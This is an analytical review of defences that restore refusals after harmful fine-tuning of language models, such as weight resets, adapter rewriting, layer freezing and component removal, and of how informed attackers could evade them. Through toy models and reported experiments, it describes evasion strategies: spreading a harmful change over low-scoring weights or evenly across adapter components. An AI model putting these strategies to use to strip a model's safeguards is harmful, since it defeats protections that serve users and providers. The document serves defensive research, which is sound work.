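The toy model may also underestimate how well restoration works, because effects in a real network don't simply add up. Suppose the harmful behaviour depends on changes in 20 successive layers, and the repair weakens each layer's contribution by 4%. If the contributions multiply, only $0.96^{20}$, or 44%, of the effect remains. Redundancy would have the opposite effect, because if any one of several layers can produce the behaviour alone, undoing the change in one of them leaves the behaviour intact. Both are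 plausible in a language model, and only experiments can show which better describes refusals.

### Breadth, low rank and unchanged weights

Many fine-tunes reach the defender as adapters, which make a low-rank change to each weight matrix. Whether the low rank helps the attacker or the defender depends on the rule for selecting which weights to reset.

The toy model's 10,000 weights can be arranged in a table of 100 rows and 100 columns. A rank-one change is the product of a column of 100 numbers and a row of 100 numbers. If none of those numbers is zero, the change alters all 10,000 weights. If only two numbers in the column are nonzero, it alters two rows, or 200 weights. A change that alters only the 100 weights on the diagonal has rank 100, the highest possible for this table.

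Yang and colleagues' rule considers only weights that fine-tuning changed. With 400 resets, a rule of that kind can undo the whole two-row change, which has the lowest possible rank, and the whole diagonal change, which has the highest. It can undo only 4% of a rank-one change whose effect is spread evenly across the table. Spreading a change over many weights therefore makes it harder for such a rule to undo, but low rank alone does not.

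Antidote, the repair by Huang and colleagues, can also delete unchanged weights, and these count toward its budget. If 400 of the 9,800 unchanged weights score higher than every weight in the two altered rows, Antidote deletes those 400 and the entire harmful change remains.

Low rank makes this kind of mistake easier, because many tiny changes can add up on a single pattern of inputs. Suppose the original weights are all about 1 in size with random signs, and a rank-one update changes each by +0.05 or −0.05. On the matching pattern of 100 inputs, each +1 or −1, the changes in a row all add in the same direction and shift its output by 5. The original weights mostly cancel out, leaving an output of about 10 in size. The shift is therefore about half as large as the original output, but each weight's score moves by only about 5%, so a ranking by size would look almost the same as before fine-tuning.

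Supporters of Antidote can reply that deleting weights may disrupt harmful answers even when it misses the harmful change. But a repair that works by damaging the model generally is likely to make the model worse at the customer's task too.

### Why the defender may still win

The case against evasion is that resetting every weight returns the original model, so a harmful fine-tune can survive only a partial reset. To evade restoration, the attacker must ensure that any reset large enough to remove the harm also lowers task performance by more than the defender will accept. Yang and colleagues set that limit at a 5% drop by default, but a defender who sees a high harmful rate after the repair can accept a larger drop and reset more weights. A full reset would also erase the training the customer requested, so for a fine-tuning service it amounts to declining the job.

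*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* points out that a provider can discard an adapter that does only harm. The attacker therefore needs a fine-tune that also does useful work the defender wants to keep.

The toy model shows how difficult that case could be. Suppose a weight's change can contribute to the customer's task as well as to the harm. If the harm is all in 200 weights and the task is spread evenly across the other 9,800, then 400 resets remove all of the harm and only 2% of the task gain. If the same weights carry the harm and the task in the same proportions, every reset removes equal shares of both. A defender who stops at a 5% task loss can then remove only 5% of the harm, whatever rule selects the weights.

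Skeptics of evasion can fairly doubt that an attacker could make the harm and the task depend on the same weights in nearly equal proportions. The two come from different training examples, and nothing in ordinary training would produce that match. But the attacker doesn't need a perfect match. The harm only has to remain strong enough that the model still answers harmful requests when the defender reaches the limit.

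The full-reset argument also assumes information and a safe original model, which some defenders don't have. A service can't tell how much of the customer's task a larger repair destroys, and a full reset restores no safety training if the adapter was made for a base model. Any defender also has to notice that the first repair failed, which requires test questions that cover the relevant harm.

#### Larger budgets

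If the defender does notice, computing time is unlikely to prevent a larger repair. The faster version of Yang and colleagues' 20-round repair took 10 minutes for a model with 2 billion weights and 230 minutes for one with 32 billion.

They also tried three budgets, resetting 0.1%, 0.2% (the default) or 0.4% of eligible weights per round. The five models in this test had learned to detect AI-written abstracts from data that included 1,500 harmful examples. Their harmful rates averaged 56.2% before the repair. Afterwards they averaged 2.9% with the 0.1% budget, 3.1% with 0.2% and 2.3% with 0.4%. Half the default budget worked about as well as twice the default, which suggests that the default resets more weights than defenders need against ordinary fine-tunes like these.

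Resetting more weights did not help every model. Raising the share reset per round from 0.2% to 0.4% lowered the harmful rate of Mistral 7B from 6.4% to 3.1%, but raised that of Gemma 2B from 1.1% to 5.1%. One likely reason is that larger steps reach the 5% limit on task loss sooner, so the repair stops early. If the harm were spread evenly across the weights, resetting more of them would help only in proportion to the number reset, and the limit on task loss would matter much more.

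The defender can also combine resets with other measures. Yang and colleagues added refusals to the same training data, one for each harmful example. When the refusals came from the same source as the harmful examples, the harmful rates were between 0.1% and 14.4%, with almost no loss of task performance. In a second test, with fewer harmful examples and refusals from a different source, Mistral 7B still answered 35.6% of the harmful questions. Evading the resets would not by itself defeat such training, but the training helps less when the defender doesn't know what the harmful data looked like.

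#### Repeated scoring

Another argument against evasion is that Yang and colleagues' repair recomputes its scores in every round, so weights that score low at first can rank higher later. The repair also measures its progress by comparing the fine-tuned and original harmful directions. In their tests, it raised the average cosine similarity between the two to between 0.97 and 0.996, depending on the model. As long as a harmful change keeps the fine-tuned direction different from the original, the repair has a gradient it can use to find more weights to reset.

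But the procedure can correct only what it measures, which is one average at one layer. In principle, a fine-tune could leave that average nearly right and still produce harmful answers, for example through changes in the last third of the layers. *Refusal Localizes* gives some reason to take this seriously, since harmful and harmless prompts remained easy to tell apart inside models that had almost stopped refusing. Repeated scoring doesn't help in the toy model, because the sensitivities there are constant and each new round moves on to the next weights in the same order.

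#### Who moves last

Repairs also let the defender act last and study the finished weights, whereas defences built into a model before fine-tuning give the attacker the chance to study them first. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 such built-in defences, which their developers had mostly tested against fixed attacks. Attacks designed with the defences in mind defeated every one that Zloczower and colleagues evaluated.

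This would be a real advantage for a human analyst who examined each model and chose a response to fit. An automatic repair with a published rule loses most of that advantage, because the defender chooses the rule before the attack and only applies it afterwards. Yang and colleagues have published their code, as have Zhang and colleagues, so an attacker can study either method in advance.

A defender could respond by choosing which weights to reset at random. In the toy model, 400 random resets remove 4% of any harmful change on average, so careful placement wouldn't help the attacker. But they would also remove only 4% of an ordinary harmful fine-tune. Choosing at random among several good selection rules might be a better compromise, if the rules pick sufficiently different weights.

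### What it costs to hide in low-scoring weights

An attacker who avoids the high-scoring weights must change the others more to get the same effect, and opponents of evasion expect this to do damage or attract attention. The toy model shows how large the penalty is. Define the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. If $n$ weights all have sensitivity $s$, the smallest total change that produces an effect $E$ is

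$$\lVert\delta\rVert_{\min} = \frac{E}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

The attacker reaches this minimum by changing all $n$ weights equally. The table compares several cases against a fine-tune that puts the whole effect into the 200 most sensitive weights. It assumes the repair ranks weights by their contribution to the harm and can reset 400 of them.

| Weights carrying the harm | Sensitivity of each | Total change needed | Change to each weight | Harm removed |
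|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 9,800 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 4% |
| 9,800 | 1/7 | 1 | 0.14 | 4% |
| 9,800 | 1/10 | 1.4 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 9,800 | 1/100 | 14 | 2.0 | 4% |

The larger group has 49 times as many weights, and the square root of 49 is 7, so the attacker can use weights with a seventh of the sensitivity without increasing the total change. At a tenth of the sensitivity, the total change is 1.4 times as large, but each weight moves only a fifth as far as in the concentrated fine-tune. A defender would have trouble treating the larger total change as suspicious, since ordinary differences in training length could easily have a similar effect.

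At a hundredth of the sensitivity, the total change is 14 times as large. A change that large would probably disrupt much of the model's other behavior, and so fail Zloczower and colleagues' condition that a successful attack preserves capabilities. It would also be easy to detect by comparing the weights with the originals. The argument against evasion is therefore strong only if sensitivity falls steeply down the ranking.

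Even a steep fall would not be conclusive, because the formula uses a weight's real effect on harmful answers, which is different from the score a repair gives it. Yang and colleagues' repair never scores weights in the last third of the network, but these can have a large effect on the model's answers, so an attacker may not need to change them much. The attacker faces the full penalty only if the saliency score accurately reflects each weight's effect.

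### Restoration as a repair for accidents

Arazzi and colleagues avoid most of this dispute by claiming less for their repair, NeWTral. It is a neural network that rewrites a whole downloaded adapter into a safer version, instead of resetting selected weights. They trained it on pairs of adapters, one made with safety examples and one without. Their threat model includes publishers who left out safety training, whether carelessly or on purpose, but a publisher who optimises an adapter against NeWTral is "out of scope". For a deployment that needs a guarantee on every prompt, they recommend treating the tool as "a mitigation, not a control".

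There is a good case for this position. Fine-tuning removes refusals by accident often enough that an easy repair is useful even if every informed attacker can beat it. Across seven base models, NeWTral cut the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13% while keeping about 88% of the adapters' knowledge, measured by how closely the answers matched those of the untreated adapter. Anyone whose adapter came from a careless publisher benefits from that reduction.

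A repair of this kind can help even against some deliberately harmful adapters. Arazzi and colleagues applied NeWTral to 14 adapters from Hugging Face, including several published for malicious purposes. Harmful answers fell from 63% to 16% for an adapter that gives risky financial advice, and from 80% to 42% for one that strips out refusals. Across all 14, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, though the results were uneven and two adapters became slightly worse. But a malicious publisher may not know or care which repairs other people run, so these results may not hold for adapters designed to evade repair.

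*Refusal Localizes* makes a similar distinction for a different protection, in which the provider freezes some layers during fine-tuning. When 5% of the examples in an adapter's training data were harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful prompts. When 15% were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%. The paper concludes that freezing protects a customer whose data is slightly harmful by accident, but "not anyone who chooses the fraction" of harmful examples.

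Supporters of the accidents-only view might add that attackers have easier options, since someone who wants a model without refusals can download one of the thousands labelled "uncensored" and has no repair to evade. This is true of people who want such a model for themselves and are content with an open one. But a customer who wants a harmful version of a closed model, or a publisher who wants unsuspecting people to run a harmful adapter, still has to evade any repair applied before the fine-tune reaches its users.

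#### Whether the scope fits the use

Limiting restoration to accidental harm makes the most sense when the people who fine-tuned a model also repair it and want the repair to work. In one of the two scenarios Yang and colleagues describe, a well-meaning developer fine-tunes an openly released model, unintentionally weakens its refusals, and applies the repair before letting others use it.

In their other scenario, a fine-tuning service like OpenAI's, they assume that the customer may break the model's refusals on purpose. Huang and colleagues, who also consider a fine-tuning service, argue that the provider has an obligation to keep the answers harmless because it delivers them through its own servers, and that it could otherwise face legal trouble. The provider cannot exclude every customer who intends to break the refusals, and it cannot tell from a harmful fine-tune alone whether the customer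 made a mistake or planned it.

Some of the repairs are also described in security terms. Zhang and colleagues call their method a defence against malicious fine-tuning. They vary the strength of the attack by raising the share of harmful examples in the training data, up to 100%, and they also test two kinds of disguised harmful prompt. But an attacker could raise that share without knowing anything about the repair, and none of these tests involves a customer who knows which two layers the method repairs.

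Yang and colleagues' paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. In their published summary, the reviewers list the range of fine-tuning scenarios, "including adversarial misalignment", among their reasons for accepting it. Here, the phrase refers to fine-tuning on harmful data by a customer who means harm. A security engineer might easily read it as covering customers who also know the repair method.

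Arazzi and colleagues are much more careful about what they claim, but their scope doesn't fit well with the setting they describe. They compare the sharing of adapters to a software supply chain, where attackers routinely adapt to the checks that others run. They also intend NeWTral to be a public download, distributed in the same way as the adapters it repairs, so a publisher could get it as easily as a recipient. The malicious adapters in their test came from publishers who had no reason to consider NeWTral. If many recipients started using it, publishers who wanted to cause harm would have a reason, and the measured success rate would no longer be a good guide to how well NeWTral works on their adapters.

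Someone who holds the accidents-only view can reply that a tool shouldn't be blamed for claims its developers never made. That seems right, and it is compatible with Zloczower and colleagues' call for tests against informed attackers before anyone claims robustness or security. A developer who claims only to repair accidents doesn't need such a test, but whatever the developer claimed, a provider does need one if it accepts training data from strangers and relies on the repair to keep the resulting models safe.

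Even if informed attackers are out of scope, a repair may not handle the remaining cases. *Refusal Localizes* tested a repair that removes the two largest components of the weight change in each table. With the training set-up used to develop the test, the repair restored 99% of the original refusal rate on Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary variations in training, none of them aimed at the repair, reduced that to as little as 35%. The fine-tuning data was harmful, so this does not directly measure accidents, but an accidental fine-tune can vary in the same ways.

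### Three cruxes

#### Whether safety is localised

If a harmful fine-tune can remove refusals only by changing one small set of weights, a repair that finds those weights will work. But if changing any of many different sets would remove refusals, an attacker can avoid the highest-scoring weights, and the 4% in the toy model becomes a real possibility.

If changing a particular region of a model brings refusals back, that region is sufficient for repairing the fine-tune tested, but this doesn't show that every harmful fine-tune has to change that region. *Refusal Localizes*, for example, identified a depth in the network at which refusals were recoverable, yet freezing every layer up to that depth did not preserve refusals against 100 harmful examples.

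#### Whether the attacker controls where the changes land

In the toy model, the attacker can set each weight freely. Publishers on a model hub have this control but customers of a fine-tuning service don't, so evasion is much more plausible on hubs.

Even a provider that controls which weights can change may not be able to stop fine-tuning from making the model harmful. In *Refusal Localizes*, the provider froze part of the network, but training removed the refusals through the remaining layers. A provider could still use this control to push the changes into weights that its repair examines closely, which might help more than a better saliency score.

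#### What evasion costs

Evasion could require a larger weight change, reduce the model's capability or make the change easier to detect. The evidence so far gives the defender little reason to expect a larger change overall. As *Refusal Localizes* froze more of the network, forcing the harm elsewhere, the total weight change fell to 0.55 times that of an unrestricted fine-tune, while the average change in each table that remained open rose to 1.57 times. Because these experiments concern frozen layers, they don't show how sensitive low-scoring weights within a layer are.

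Detection looks more promising for the defender. In the same paper, a fine-tune designed to evade the repair succeeded without changing the weights more in total than a comparison fine-tune did, but its changes were unusually even, which made it easy to distinguish from 75 harmless ones. Arazzi and colleagues found that an informed publisher could counteract NeWTral, but only with changes that pointed against the correction it would have made. Someone with a suitable reference adapter could see this. They did not build a detector based on this finding, so for now a publisher would risk exposure only if the recipient knew to look for such changes.

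## Whether refusal depends on weights that can be picked out

Repairs that reset a few selected weights assume that refusal depends on a small part of the model. Good evidence supports some versions of this assumption, but under most versions an attacker could still evade the repair.

### What would rule out evasion

Suppose a toy model has two weights, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. A harmful prompt gives the input $x = 1$, and the model refuses whenever $ax + bx$ is above 0.5. Setting $a$ to zero stops the refusals, so $a$ is necessary for refusal in the original model. If a fine-tune has changed $a$ to zero, resetting it brings the refusals back, so resetting $a$ is sufficient to repair that fine-tune. But another fine-tune could leave $a$ alone and change $b$ to −1. The sum is then zero, so the model answers harmful prompts, and resetting $a$ changes nothing because $a$ still has its original value.

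A defender who wants to rule out evasion needs a stronger claim, namely that every harmful fine-tune has to change at least one weight in a particular set. Call such a set a bottleneck. If $S$ is the set and $\Delta\theta_S$ is the part of the weight change that falls inside it, the claim is

$$\Delta\theta_S = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the model with weights } \theta + \Delta\theta \text{ still refuses}$$

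Resetting the weights in $S$ makes $\Delta\theta_S$ zero whatever the attacker did, so if the claim is true, the repaired model refuses. The defender wouldn't need to score the fine-tuned model, because $S$ depends only on the original. In the toy model, the only bottleneck is $a$ and $b$ together, which are all of its weights. Every model has this trivial bottleneck, so the practical question is whether a model has one small enough to reset without losing its ability to do the customer's task.

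Freezing $S$ during fine-tuning tests the claim directly, because it also keeps $\Delta\theta_S$ at zero. A single model that answers harmful requests after fine-tuning with $S$ frozen is enough to prove that $S$ is not a bottleneck.

### Weights that refusals need

Early studies of safety training made it plausible that refusal depends on a small set of weights. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found that safety training makes only small changes to the weights of a model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. These changes mostly affect unsafe prompts, pushing them towards inputs that the weight matrix maps to zero. Jain and colleagues found this in small models trained on artificial data, then looked for the same effects in Llama models.

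Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, went looking for the individual weights. They ran two Llama 2 chat models on harmful requests paired with refusals, and gave each weight $w$ the score

$$I(w) = \text{average of } \left| w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|$$

where $L$ is the loss on the refusal. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They then computed the same score on ordinary instructions and answers. Their safety-critical weights are those that rank high for refusals, minus any that also rank high for ordinary text. (The paper calls individual weights neurons.)

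Deleting fewer than 3% of the weights in Llama 2 7B Chat raised attack success from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. Without the subtraction step, deleting the weights with the highest refusal scores also removed the refusals, but accuracy fell to about 35%. Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of those replies may have been useless to an attacker.

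They found something similar for ranks, the simple patterns that add up to a weight matrix. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, about 2.5%, made the model much less safe. In one case it stopped refusing 71% of harmful prompts, while its accuracy stayed at 58%. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that changing fewer than 0.1% of the values the MLPs compute cut refusals by more than half in models with 1 to 72 billion weights.

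These experiments show that some weights are necessary for refusal in a particular model at a particular time, but they give much less evidence about which weights a fine-tune could use. In the toy model, $b$ scores zero on Wei and colleagues' formula because its value is zero, yet changing $b$ affects the sum as much as changing $a$. Few weights in a real model are exactly zero, but small ones get low scores for the same reason.

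*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* applied a similar method to the weights that a model needs to write harmful answers. Deleting the top-ranked weights, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, sharply reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts or manipulations designed to get around refusals. The reduction persisted when the researchers also disabled the model's refusals, though the model then often produced incoherent text. Deleting the next weights in the ranking, or random weights of similar size, did not have this effect.

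A defender might prefer this to restoring refusals, since a model that can't write a harmful answer has less need to refuse. But the paper claims only that the identified weights are necessary, not that they are sufficient, since a model that keeps only those weights collapses. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also largely restored the harmful answers, although some of the new ones looked harmful but contained nothing usable. Weights that are necessary before fine-tuning may therefore not be necessary afterwards. This is weaker evidence than a freezing test, because training might have rebuilt the deleted weights instead of using others.

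### Separating safety from general ability

Resetting a small set of refusal weights is useful to a defender only if the model can still do the customer's task afterwards. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested a related idea, that safety has its own directions in the space of weights, where a direction is a pattern of change across many weights. For five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion weights, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and extracted the directions in which alignment had changed each matrix most.

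The alignment directions seem to be ones along which any change has a large effect on the model, rather than ones specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. Both weight changes lay along the alignment directions to about the same degree, and no more than along random directions. But the part of a change that lay along the alignment directions had a stronger effect than an equally large part along random directions, improving the mathematics score more in the harmless fine-tunes and increasing harmfulness more in the harmful ones.

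They then fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and removed the alignment directions from the resulting weight change. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate but accuracy more slowly, so targeting the supposed alignment directions was worse than choosing at random. However, there was not much harm to remove. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the mixture had raised harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5, and accuracy from 74% to 81%.

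They also measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlap. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning affect safety in opposite ways, so if safety had its own region, these two changes should overlap the most, but they never did. In the aligned models, the largest overlap was between the harmful and the mathematics fine-tunes.

Wei and colleagues removed refusals and left general ability mostly intact, which seems to conflict with this, but the two groups attempted different things. Wei and colleagues broke the refusals of an aligned model, while Ponkshe and colleagues tried to remove the harm from a fine-tune without losing the rest of what it had learned. It could easily be true that refusals are simple to break and that harm is difficult to filter out, which would be bad for defenders.

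Ponkshe and colleagues also tested only directions, each of which changes many weights together in fixed proportions. Resetting well-chosen individual weights might separate harm from the task better, as Yang and colleagues' resets apparently do for ordinary fine-tunes.

The overlap still weakens the skeptics' argument that the harm and the task are unlikely to depend on the same weights. In these experiments, harmful and useful training shared directions without anyone trying to make them. That is well short of the nearly equal proportions that would defeat a reset, but it may give an attacker a starting point.

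### Restoring refusals through part of the model

Yang and colleagues showed that resetting a small share of the weights can restore refusal after an ordinary harmful fine-tune. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) gives similar evidence. It transplanted weights between models from two families and found that the MLPs accounted for most of the refusal behavior that transferred. Layers 8 to 11, around the middle of the network, were repeatedly the most important.

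Guo and colleagues located the decisive point at the other end of the network, after the final layer. They gave the same harmful prompts to an aligned Llama 3.1 8B and to a copy fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples. One layer at a time, they replaced the copy's hidden state at the start of its reply with the aligned model's and measured the refusal margin, which is how much more strongly the model favors words that open a refusal over words that open a compliant answer. Replacing the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin that fine-tuning had removed. Putting the copy's state into the aligned model made the aligned model's margin negative.

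Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the final layer's computation is the dominant cause of the change seems too strong. The state after the final layer already contains the result of everything the earlier layers did, and only a short last step turns it into word probabilities, so transferring that state would restore most of the margin almost wherever the damage was. The experiment also replaced hidden states, not weights, so it can't show which weights a repair should reset.

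Their retraining results are better evidence that refusals are recoverable. Training every weight on 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples had raised the harmful rate of their Llama models to about 70%. Fifty safety examples were enough to restore the refusals, and the same number worked for Qwen 2.5 7B. The models mostly kept their general ability, although one Llama model lost 10.6 points on a reading comprehension test.

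Fifty examples seem too few to teach a model from scratch to refuse many kinds of harmful request, so the fine-tuned models could probably still recognise such requests but had stopped refusing them. Guo and colleagues also forced replies to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. This lowered the harmful rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another that had received more safety training. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the models' knowledge must have survived fine-tuning. But any language model is likely to continue an apology with something like a refusal, so this result is weaker evidence than the retraining.

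If the capacity to refuse survives fine-tuning, a defender has good reason to expect that some repair will work. That repair could be retraining, which can adjust any weight, rather than a reset of selected weights. The fine-tuning data in these experiments was also harmless, so nothing had made the damage hard to undo.

Experiments differ on which layers are sufficient to restore refusals. The transplant results point to the middle layers and Guo and colleagues' results to the last one, while Zhang and colleagues restored refusals by training a new adapter on layers their own rule had not picked. Differences in method explain some of this variation, but it also suggests that refusals can return through many parts of a model, so none of those parts is necessarily a bottleneck.

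### Going around the selected weights

Wei and colleagues tested the bottleneck claim by freezing the weights that scored highest for safety while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the resulting models did not refuse.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
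| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Wei and colleagues consider freezing weights an effective countermeasure only when fine-tuning uses 10 examples and more than half of the weights are frozen. Even then, the model failed to refuse nearly a quarter of the prompts. With 100 examples, freezing almost half of the weights made no difference.

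None of these sets is a bottleneck. If a defender took the model trained on 100 examples with 48.1% of its weights frozen and reset the frozen weights, the model would still fail to refuse 94% of the prompts, because those weights already have their original values. Any repair meant to preserve performance on the fine-tuning task would also have to reset far fewer weights than that.

The training data was harmless, so nobody had designed it to get around the frozen weights. Someone trying to get around them should do at least as well. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports the same outcome in all six of its models when they were trained on harmful examples with whole layers frozen.

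Wei and colleagues tested only one model and one ranking, and a better ranking might find a set of weights that does protect the model when frozen. But any bottleneck in this model would have to include some of the weights that their score placed in the bottom third, since freezing all the others did not protect it. When nothing is frozen, ordinary fine-tuning may well still do much of its damage by changing the high-scoring weights, which would explain why resets usually succeed.

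Whether a harmful fine-tune survives also depends on how the restoration method chooses which weights to reset. A fine-tune that works by changing low-scoring weights could survive Wu and colleagues' IRR, which computes importance scores from the original model. Yang and colleagues' rule uses scores from the fine-tuned model instead, so it would reset the altered $b$ in the toy model.

#### Alternative pathways

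Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create alternative pathways that bypass the model's original safety mechanism, a hypothesis they credit to Lee and colleagues. This is plausible because all layers of a language model read from and add to the same running hidden state, known as the residual stream. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026), a study of how to preserve a model's existing abilities during fine-tuning, points out that freezing weights leaves this shared stream connected. A frozen weight still does the same calculation, but earlier layers can change the numbers it receives, and later layers can override what it contributes.

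Guo and colleagues observed something like an override. They translated the hidden state after each layer into word scores to see at which layer the model begins to favor refusal. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. The refusal mechanism apparently still ran but was outweighed, much as $b$ outweighs $a$ in the toy model.

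Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied the reverse of safety restoration. They edited the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion weights to suppress a direction in the hidden states associated with refusal. The average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned all the weights on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset where they estimate about 0.1% of the answers are refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, and on average the edit lost 69% of its effect.

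One would expect that training had simply reversed the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues compared the edit $E$ with the weight change $U$ from the later fine-tuning:

$$\text{share reversed} = -\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^2}$$

The numerator multiplies the two changes weight by weight and adds up the results. The share is 1 if fine-tuning exactly undoes the edit and 0 if it moves the weights in an unrelated direction. Across 20 runs, including some with a second edit that made answers shorter, the share never exceeded 0.79%. Models that recovered more of their old behavior had not reversed significantly more of the edit.

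A defender who resets weights expects the old behavior to return with the old values, but here refusals returned while the edited weights hardly moved towards those values. If training can restore refusals without undoing the edit that suppresses them, it can plausibly bring back harmful answers without changing the weights that protect refusals.

The comparison has limits. The models had learned to refuse before the edit, so refusal may return more readily than other behavior. Refusal also returned only under some kinds of training. Reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scored the answers, undid just 2% of the edit's effect. Glass and colleagues did not trace how refusals returned, so the alternative pathway remains an inference based on the original one staying blocked.

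#### Different corrections for different adapters

If all harmful fine-tunes damaged the same weights in the same way, one correction would repair all of them. Arazzi and colleagues tested this on the adapter pairs they had made to train NeWTral, which included a safe and an unsafe adapter for Qwen 2.5 7B in each of eight professional subjects. They calculated each subject's correction by subtracting the unsafe adapter's effect on the weights from the safe one's. Across 5,488 comparisons between subjects, the corrections had a mean cosine similarity of 0.028, and all fell between −0.30 and 0.30. By comparison, an unsafe adapter and its own safe version had a mean similarity of 0.207. The change that makes a medical adapter safe is therefore nearly unrelated to the one that makes a legal adapter safe.

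This is a serious problem for a repair that applies one estimated safety direction to every adapter. It is less of a problem for resets, because two corrections can have a cosine near zero and still involve the same weights. For example, raising two weights by 1 each and raising one by 1 while lowering the other by 1 are changes with a cosine of zero, but resetting both weights would undo either change. Part of the difference between subjects may also be ordinary variation between training runs. Comparing several safety-trained versions of the same adapter would show how much.

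Arazzi and colleagues acknowledge that a correction covering several directions at once might still work for many adapters. Their base models did not refuse requests to begin with, so the corrections are evidence about how training adds refusals, not how a fine-tune removes them. At most, they make it more plausible that weight changes with little in common can produce the same behavior.

The effect on hidden states was much more uniform than the weight changes behind it. When Arazzi and colleagues repaired an adapter new to their tool, the hidden states moved along a refusal direction taken from the base model, by 36.7 units for harmful prompts and 6.1 for harmless ones. A selection rule like Yang and colleagues', which measures how a fine-tune has changed the hidden states, therefore has a more consistent basis than a list of weights chosen in advance.

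## What happened when attackers knew the repair

No published attack appears to target Yang and colleagues' reset rule or Antidote. The closest evidence comes from two papers that tested other defences against attackers who knew about them. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* covers layer freezing and a repair that removes the largest parts of a fine-tune's weight change. Arazzi and colleagues tested NeWTral, their tool for rewriting adapters, against a publisher who had a copy of the tool. In both papers, an informed attacker got a model past the defence, and the model still answered most harmful requests. How far these results apply to resets depends on how closely the tested defences resemble resets and on what the attacker controlled.

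### Freezing the layers that restore refusal

To decide which layers to freeze, *Refusal Localizes* first looked for the depth at which a harmful fine-tune could still recover its refusals. It ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and, at a single layer, replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden states with the original's for the prompt and every token of the reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers numbered 0 to 31, replacing the states at layer 12 restored almost no refusals. At layer 15, the model refused 77% to 91% of harmful prompts, close to the original's 92% to 96%. The later layers could evidently still produce a refusal given the right input, so the earlier layers looked like the ones to protect.

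Fine-tuning Llama on 100 harmful examples with layers 0 to 17 frozen still left it refusing at most 1% of harmful prompts. The other five models, each frozen up to its own recovery depth, refused at most 4%. In the frozen Llama model, overwriting hidden states now restored refusals only from about layer 27 or 28, because the damage had moved into layers that training could still change.

Freezing some layers during training did make the answers less harmful. On OLMo 2 13B, the harmful rate fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. On Llama the improvement was small, from 94–98% to 89–92%. Some replies neither refused nor helped. One repeated a request for a program to steal company data, then called it illegal and unethical. Across the six models, freezing raised the share of such replies from 7% to 30%.

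Leaving fewer layers open helped some models. With only the last layer open, OLMo 2 13B still refused at least 90% of harmful prompts and gave no harmful answers. Four of the other models refused at most 13%, although one of them, Qwen 2.5 14B, also rarely gave harmful answers. Leaving only the first four layers open protected none of the six models, and their rates of harmful answers ranged from 50% to 95%.

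The paper describes an attacker who knows which layers are frozen but doesn't use that knowledge. The attacker trains the model on harmful examples in the ordinary way, which adjusts whichever layers are unfrozen. A customer of a fine-tuning service who had never heard of the defence could therefore get the same result, provided the examples passed the provider's screening. The number of examples mattered more than what the attacker knew. On Llama, freezing still preserved refusals after training on ten harmful examples, but not after training on 25.

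### Removing the largest parts of the weight change

*Refusal Localizes* also tested a repair that a defender can apply after training. A weight change can be written as a sum of simple components, each the product of a column of numbers and a row of numbers. The adapters in these experiments had rank 16, so the change to each table had up to 16 components:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_{16}$$

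Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the column and row, scaled to length 1, and $\sigma_i$ is the component's strength. The repair subtracts the two strongest components from every table and keeps the rest. It needs the original weights but no harmful prompts.

After short fine-tunes on four models, the repair restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100%. Removing two components at random never raised them above 26%. The repaired models also refused fewer than 1% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, so they had not started refusing everything.

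In an ordinary harmful fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B, the two strongest components hold about 60% of the squared size of the weight change. An attacker who knows this can train the model to spread the change almost evenly over all 16 components, which leaves 15% in the top two. Three models fine-tuned this way refused no harmful prompts after the repair, and their harmful rate was 94% to 98%, almost the same as before the repair. Ordinary fine-tunes in the same comparison recovered to refusing between 26% and 66% of harmful prompts, so the repair was unreliable under these training conditions even without an informed attacker.

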